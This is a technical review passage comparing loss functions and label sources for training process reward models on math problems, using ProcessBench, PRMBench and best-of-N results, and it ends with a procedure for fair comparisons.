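*Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* is mainly about a new kind of step label, contrastive pointwise mutual information (CPMI). CPMI is how much a step raises a language model's log-probability of the right answer, minus how much it raises that of some wrong answers. Computing it requires no rollouts. The researchers labelled 80,000 Math-Shepherd solutions both with CPMI and with success rates from eight rollouts per step, then trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen PRM on each set of labels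 with each of three losses. The last column of the table is best-of-8 accuracy on the 500 MATH problems.

| Loss | Labels | ProcessBench | PRMBench | Best-of-8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | Rollouts | 27.7 | 38.8 | 45.4 |
| Squared error | Rollouts | 31.0 | 43.1 | 45.4 |
| Q-value ranking | Rollouts | 37.9 | 45.4 | 44.0 |
| Cross-entropy | CPMI | 34.6 | 58.8 | 48.2 |
| Squared error | CPMI | 35.5 | 59.9 | 47.2 |
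| Q-value ranking | CPMI | 35.6 | 56.7 | 46.2 |

With rollout labels, the ranking loss did best on both step-level tests, ProcessBench and PRMBench, and worst in best-of-8. With CPMI labels, its lead over cross-entropy on ProcessBench shrank from 10.2 points to 1.0, and it came last on PRMBench. The researchers remark that the ProcessBench gain from ranking on rollout labels does not transfer to PRMBench. The resulting PRM did score below the CPMI-trained PRMs there, which all reached at least 56.7, but ranking still beat the other two losses on rollout labels. Changing the labels moved PRMBench scores by 11 to 20 points, compared with at most 6.6 for changing the loss.

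The training labels may have differed along with the loss. Cross-entropy and squared error can use graded labels directly, but the ranking loss needs every step marked correct or wrong, and the researchers don't explain how they converted the graded labels.

*The Bidirectional Process Reward Model* proposes a PRM that reads each solution forwards and backwards. Its baselines are ordinary PRMs, trained on about 398,000 Math-Shepherd solutions with the same three losses: cross-entropy (CE), squared error (SE) and Q-value ranking (QR, with a margin of 4). The researchers tested them on the candidate solutions that Li and Li had released, and chose the candidate whose lowest step score was highest. The table gives the accuracy of the ordinary PRMs, averaged over N = 8, 16, 32, 64 and 128.

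| Generator | Base model of the PRM | MATH, CE | MATH, SE | MATH, QR | GSM-Plus, CE | GSM-Plus, SE | GSM-Plus, QR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaMath | Rho-Math-1B | 18.48 | 22.32 | 23.36 | 36.64 | 40.09 | 42.06 |
| MetaMath | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 32.80 | 35.68 | 36.20 | 51.90 | 55.87 | 54.81 |
| MetaMath | DeepSeek-Math-7B | 31.64 | 34.20 | 32.24 | 53.29 | 56.27 | 54.84 |
| MuggleMath | Rho-Math-1B | 18.88 | 16.04 | 18.56 | 33.68 | 38.81 | 41.84 |
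| MuggleMath | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 25.88 | 31.76 | 30.96 | 53.41 | 53.23 | 54.17 |
| MuggleMath | DeepSeek-Math-7B | 25.08 | 31.44 | 28.52 | 53.58 | 56.55 | 55.30 |
| Llama | Rho-Math-1B | 32.76 | 34.40 | 34.80 | 64.14 | 66.69 | 67.23 |
| Llama | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 41.44 | 41.76 | 44.20 | 68.76 | 69.82 | 70.17 |
| Llama | DeepSeek-Math-7B | 40.24 | 42.52 | 40.56 | 68.88 | 70.07 | 70.75 |

Ranking beat cross-entropy in 17 of the 18 comparisons. It also beat squared error in all six comparisons with Rho-Math-1B, but in only one of six with DeepSeek-Math-7B. Some of these wins mean little because, on MATH, seven of the nine Rho results are below the accuracy of picking one of the same candidates at random.

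The DeepSeek rows come from nearly the same setup as Li and Li's main experiment, with the same training data, the same candidates and apparently the same base model. At N = 128 on Llama's MATH solutions, PQM with a margin of 4 beat cross-entropy by 8.0 points in Li and Li's experiment but by only 1.2 points here. Squared error scored below cross-entropy throughout Li and Li's MATH results but above it here for all three generators. Details of the training recipe can evidently reverse the ranking of the losses.

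The researchers also ran the Qwen-based PRMs on ProcessBench, with these F1 scores:

| Part of ProcessBench | Cross-entropy | Squared error | Q-value ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 37.8 | 50.7 | 43.0 |
| MATH | 37.7 | 21.1 | 28.6 |
| OlympiadBench | 13.3 | 8.1 | 9.5 |
| Omni-MATH | 26.0 | 5.4 | 14.0 |
| Average | 28.7 | 21.3 | 23.8 |

Cross-entropy was the weakest loss for this base model in best-of-N, but it is the strongest here on every part except GSM8K.

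Jia and colleagues trained PRMs on Math-Shepherd with both cross-entropy and the ranking loss, as baselines for their method. The next table shows their results for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model alongside those of the other two studies. The best-of-N columns show results on the MATH problems, averaged over each study's own generators and values of N, so only comparisons within a row make sense.

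| Study | ProcessBench, cross-entropy | ProcessBench, ranking | Best-of-N, cross-entropy | Best-of-N, ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information*, rollout labels | 27.7 | 37.9 | 45.4 | 44.0 |
| *The Bidirectional Process Reward Model*, Qwen base | 28.7 | 23.8 | 33.4 | 37.1 |
| Jia and colleagues | 27.8 | 38.1 | 53.8 | 52.0 |

In every row, the loss that does better on ProcessBench does worse in best-of-N, so someone could support either loss by quoting a single column from a single study.

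There is less evidence on pairwise losses. In the tree-search comparison by Yazdani and colleagues, which used the same rollouts for both losses, Bradley-Terry beat squared error by 0.3 to 4.3 points with a 1.5-billion-parameter PRM and by 0.3 to 9.6 points with a 7-billion-parameter PRM. The comparison measures how well the PRM guides a search but doesn't measure its step accuracy.

### Why the two measures disagree

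ProcessBench applies one threshold to solutions to many problems, while best-of-N compares only solutions to the same problem. A PRM that scores every step on hard problems too low will therefore get a poor F1, but it may still choose the same candidates as it would without this bias.

Zhang and colleagues, of Alibaba's Qwen team, found that step accuracy and best-of-N accuracy diverged when they compared sources of labels. They trained 7-billion-parameter PRMs on each source and averaged best-of-8 accuracy over seven benchmarks. Majority voting scored 66.2%.

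| Source of labels | Training solutions | Best-of-8 | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts (Math-Shepherd) | 440,000 | 64.3 | 28.9 |
| Rollouts (their own data) | 860,000 | 65.9 | 40.1 |
| Judge model (the same solutions) | 860,000 | 65.3 | 46.5 |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 64.9 | 56.5 |

Among the last three rows, the best-of-8 ranking is the reverse of the ProcessBench ranking. The rows for the judge and for their own rollouts give the cleanest comparison because they use the same solutions. On the OlympiadBench part of ProcessBench, the rollout-trained PRM passed 41.3% of the correct solutions, while the judge-trained one passed 97.1%. This fits the problem of level described above, since correct steps on hard problems often get low rollout labels.

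Zhang and colleagues put more weight on right answers reached through flawed steps. Suppose one candidate solution contains two errors that cancel out and reaches the right answer, while another contains one error and reaches a wrong answer. A perfect step checker would mark both as flawed, which gives no basis for choosing the first. A PRM that has learned to predict whether the final answer is correct would score the first higher, and best-of-N would count that choice as a success.

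ProcessBench contains 521 solutions with a correct final answer but a wrong step. On those from MATH, the PRM trained on human labels located the error in 50.0% of cases, and a PRM trained on Math-Shepherd did so in 9.6%. Among PRMs trained on labels from rollouts, a judge model and people, those that were better at these cases were worse in best-of-8. Best-of-N results may depend little on how well a model checks steps. The Qwen team's 72-billion-parameter outcome reward model reached 68.9% in best-of-8 and their final PRM of the same size reached 69.3%, although the outcome model scored 38.9 on ProcessBench and the PRM scored 78.3.

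However, the best-of-8 differences between label sources are small and come mostly from one benchmark. The rollout-trained PRM led the human-trained one by 4.8 points on Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, and by an average of 0.4 points on the other six. This is too little evidence to conclude that human labels make a PRM worse at choosing solutions.

### The aggregation rule

With a PRM trained on rollouts, a low score on an early step may reflect only the difficulty of the problem. Suppose the steps of one solution score 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9, and those of another score 0.5, 0.5 and 0.4. Ranking by the minimum score selects the second solution, while ranking by the last score selects the first.

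Zhang and colleagues compared rules for combining step scores. Using the last score worked clearly better than taking the product or the minimum for several rollout-trained PRMs, but the product and the minimum worked better for PRMs trained on labels from people or a judge.

This matters for the case for ranking losses, because *The Bidirectional Process Reward Model* and Li and Li both trained on rollout labels and selected solutions by their minimum step score. If cross-entropy gains more than ranking from switching to the last score, some of ranking's lead comes from the selection rule rather than the loss. However, the two rules often give a solution the same score. Zhang and colleagues found that, for four publicly released PRMs, the lowest score fell on the final step in more than 40% of solutions.

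Jia and colleagues combined step scores by multiplying them for their cross-entropy PRM and taking the minimum for PQM, as earlier papers had done with each. The two models in their best-of-N comparison therefore differ in both the loss and the rule for combining scores. They also differ in how batches were formed and in the number of output layers, with two for cross-entropy and one for PQM.

The rule for combining step scores can greatly change the size of one loss's lead over another. *The Bidirectional Process Reward Model* tests its bidirectional version with four rules. On MuggleMath's MATH solutions with the Qwen base model, the ranking loss led cross-entropy by 1.6 points with the product, 2.2 with the minimum, 3.1 with the mean and 12.2 with the maximum. The maximum is a poor rule because one good step cannot make up for an error, but the other three are common. *Towards Robust Process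 Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* reports best-of-8 under three scoring rules, so readers can see whether a result depends on one of them.

### The threshold

A score of 0.5 has no fixed meaning for a PRM trained by ranking, so each such PRM needs its own threshold. Jia and colleagues tried different thresholds for PQM on the MATH part of ProcessBench and chose 0.2.

Jia and colleagues did not search for a threshold for the cross-entropy PRM. They used its ordinary yes-or-no predictions, which are very lenient under the any-success rule. Zhang and colleagues' PRM with the same base model and training data passed 96.6% of the correct solutions in the MATH part but found the first error in only 18.9% of the flawed ones. A higher threshold might have balanced these two rates, so part of PQM's 10.3-point lead in Jia and colleagues' comparison could come from the threshold.

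The choice of threshold is unlikely to explain every lead one loss has over another. *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* used the threshold with the best F1 for each benchmark, and the ranking loss was still 10.2 points ahead on rollout labels. Choosing the threshold on the test data makes every score somewhat too high, but it gives all the losses the same advantage. *The Bidirectional Process Reward Model* gives no threshold for its ProcessBench results. If it was 0.5 throughout, that would have put the ranking loss at a disadvantage and could explain why ranking did worse there.

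Agrawal and colleagues plotted the share of errors missed against the share of correct steps rejected for PRISM, so the comparison doesn't depend on a single threshold. AUC summarizes this kind of curve in one number. Both the curve and AUC still pool steps from different problems, so they penalize a pairwise-trained PRM whose overall score level varies between prefixes.

### Sampling error and training runs

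If a PRM picks a right answer for a share $a$ of $n$ problems, the standard error of that share is

$$\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{n}}$$

At 50% accuracy, the standard error is 2.2 percentage points on the 500 MATH problems, 1.0 point on the 2,400 GSM-Plus questions, and 5 points on the 100 MATH problems in Agrawal and colleagues' search tests.

Two PRMs that choose from the same candidates usually succeed and fail on many of the same problems, so the error of their difference is smaller than these figures suggest. Only the problems where exactly one of them is right affect the comparison. If the first PRM alone is right on $b$ problems and the second alone on $c$, the difference is $(b-c)/n$ and its standard error is

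$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

With $b=35$ and $c=25$ on 500 problems, the first PRM leads by 2.0 points with a standard error of 1.5. With $b=15$ and $c=5$, the lead is the same but the standard error is 0.9. A reader who sees only the accuracies cannot tell these cases apart. In the CPMI study, for example, cross-entropy leads ranking by 1.4 points, or seven problems. That lead would exceed two standard errors only if the two PRMs had different outcomes on about a dozen problems or fewer.

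This formula accounts only for variation from the choice of problems. Retraining the same PRM with a different random seed also changes the result, and *The Bidirectional Process Reward Model* used one seed for its main comparison. An extra experiment in the paper averaged the scores of two cross-entropy PRMs trained with different seeds. Compared with the main comparison's single PRM, accuracy on MuggleMath's solutions rose from 25.9% to 30.4% on MATH and fell from 53.4% to 50.3% on GSM-Plus. Averaging two equally good PRMs would not normally lower accuracy by three points, so changing the seed probably affects accuracy about as much as changing the loss does.

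*Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* also reports two ProcessBench averages, 34.6 and 39.5, for what appear to be the same labels and loss. With those labels, models trained with all three losses scored within one point of each other.

### The number of candidates

The order of the losses can change with N. These are the MATH accuracies of the ordinary DeepSeek-based PRMs in *The Bidirectional Process Reward Model* on Llama's solutions:

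| Loss | N = 8 | N = 16 | N = 32 | N = 64 | N = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 39.8 | 39.6 | 39.2 | 41.4 | 41.2 |
| Squared error | 42.0 | 43.6 | 42.6 | 42.4 | 42.0 |
| Q-value ranking | 40.8 | 41.4 | 38.0 | 40.2 | 42.4 |

The ranking loss is last at N = 32 and first at N = 128. Averaging over N makes such chance results less likely, but the five columns are not independent experiments because they use the same problems and overlapping candidates. *Cheap to Draw, Expensive to Trust* (Sarkar and Baichoo, 2026) calculates how many sampled answers are needed to guarantee a whole curve of accuracy against N. In its test on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam, one curve required 79,133 answers.

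A PRM's worst mistakes also affect best-of-N more when N is large, because the highest score among more candidates tends to be more extreme. When choosing from eight MetaMath solutions per question, the Rho-based cross-entropy PRM picked a right answer for 43.6% of the GSM-Plus questions, but when choosing from 128, it did so for only 29.5%. A loss may look better at N = 128 only because it produces fewer wrong solutions with extremely high scores.

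### Settings tuned on the test set

PQM's ranking loss has a margin that needs tuning, and cross-entropy has no equivalent setting. If a researcher tries five margins on the test problems and reports the best result, the ranking loss gets four more chances than cross-entropy to score well by luck. If all five margins are equally good and each measured accuracy has independent noise with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the best measured accuracy will be 1.7 points too high on average.

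Jia and colleagues' method learns from final answers through a weighted average of the step scores, and a temperature controls how far the weights favour the likeliest error. They tried 20 temperatures on the MATH part of ProcessBench and used the best one for the other three parts, which limits the bias from tuning on test data. Their method beat PQM by 2.0 points across all four parts but by only 1.0 across the three other than MATH. The smaller figure is the fairer estimate because it excludes the data used for tuning.

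### How false positives limit best-of-N

Step errors and best-of-N accuracy are connected, and Agrawal and colleagues derived a simple form of the connection. Suppose a verifier only accepts or rejects whole solutions, and best-of-N picks at random among the accepted ones. Let $p$ be the share of sampled solutions that are right, $\alpha$ the share of wrong solutions that the verifier accepts, and $\beta$ the share of right solutions that it rejects. Accepted right solutions make up $p(1-\beta)$ of all samples and accepted wrong ones $(1-p)\alpha$. As N grows, the chance that the verifier rejects every candidate vanishes, and accuracy approaches the share of accepted solutions that are right:

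$$\frac{p(1-\beta)}{p(1-\beta)+(1-p)\alpha}$$

If the verifier never rejects a right solution, this becomes

$$\frac{p}{p+(1-p)\alpha}$$

For $p=0.4$, the ceiling is 0.49 at $\alpha=0.69$ and 0.59 at $\alpha=0.47$. Accuracy is practically at the ceiling by N = 8, because even at the lower $\alpha$ the verifier rejects all eight candidates only about once in 10,000 times.

Agrawal and colleagues conclude that false positives set a ceiling on accuracy, while false negatives (correct solutions that are rejected) only slow the approach to it. The claim about false negatives holds only when $\alpha$ is zero; otherwise, $\beta$ also lowers the ceiling. If $\beta$ were 0.04 in the first case and 0.13 in the second, the ceilings would be 0.48 and 0.55, and the gain would shrink from ten points to seven.

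The two values of $\alpha$ match PRISM's false-positive rates on PRMBench before and after training, but those rates are per step, while the formula uses rates per solution. Suppose a wrong solution contains three wrong steps, the verifier accepts it only if it accepts all three, and its mistakes are independent. Then 0.69 per step becomes 0.33 per solution and 0.47 becomes 0.10, which puts the ceilings at 0.67 and 0.87. Under the same assumptions, a verifier that rejects 13% of correct steps would reject two thirds of correct eight-step solutions. Mistakes within a solution are not actually independent, so $\alpha$ and $\beta$ have to be measured on whole solutions.

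A PRM also gives graded scores, and best-of-N picks the solution with the highest score. With many candidates, the mix of right and wrong solutions at the top of the scale therefore matters more than the false-positive rate at an ordinary threshold. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) uses the verifier's whole ROC curve, which plots the fraction of right solutions accepted against the fraction of wrong ones accepted at every threshold. This curve and how well the generator's samples cover the good solutions together determine how far a sampling method falls short of the best possible one.

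### A procedure for a fair comparison

1. Train every PRM on the same solutions and labels, with the same base model and output layer. Tune the learning rate and any margin on separate problems, with the same number of trials for each loss. Use at least three seeds.
2. Choose a threshold for each PRM on human-labelled solutions outside the test set. Report the share of first errors found and the share of correct solutions passed, along with F1.
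3. For losses that compare alternative steps, also report how often the PRM prefers the correct step after the same prefix.
4. Run best-of-N on a fixed, published set of candidates from at least two generators. Include a random choice, a majority vote and the share of problems with at least one right candidate.
5. Give results for the minimum, the product and the last score, at every N, or fix one rule and one N before looking at the test results.
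6. For each pair of PRMs, count the problems that only one of them gets right, and compute the standard error from those counts. Treat a lead as real only if it is also larger than the differences between seeds.
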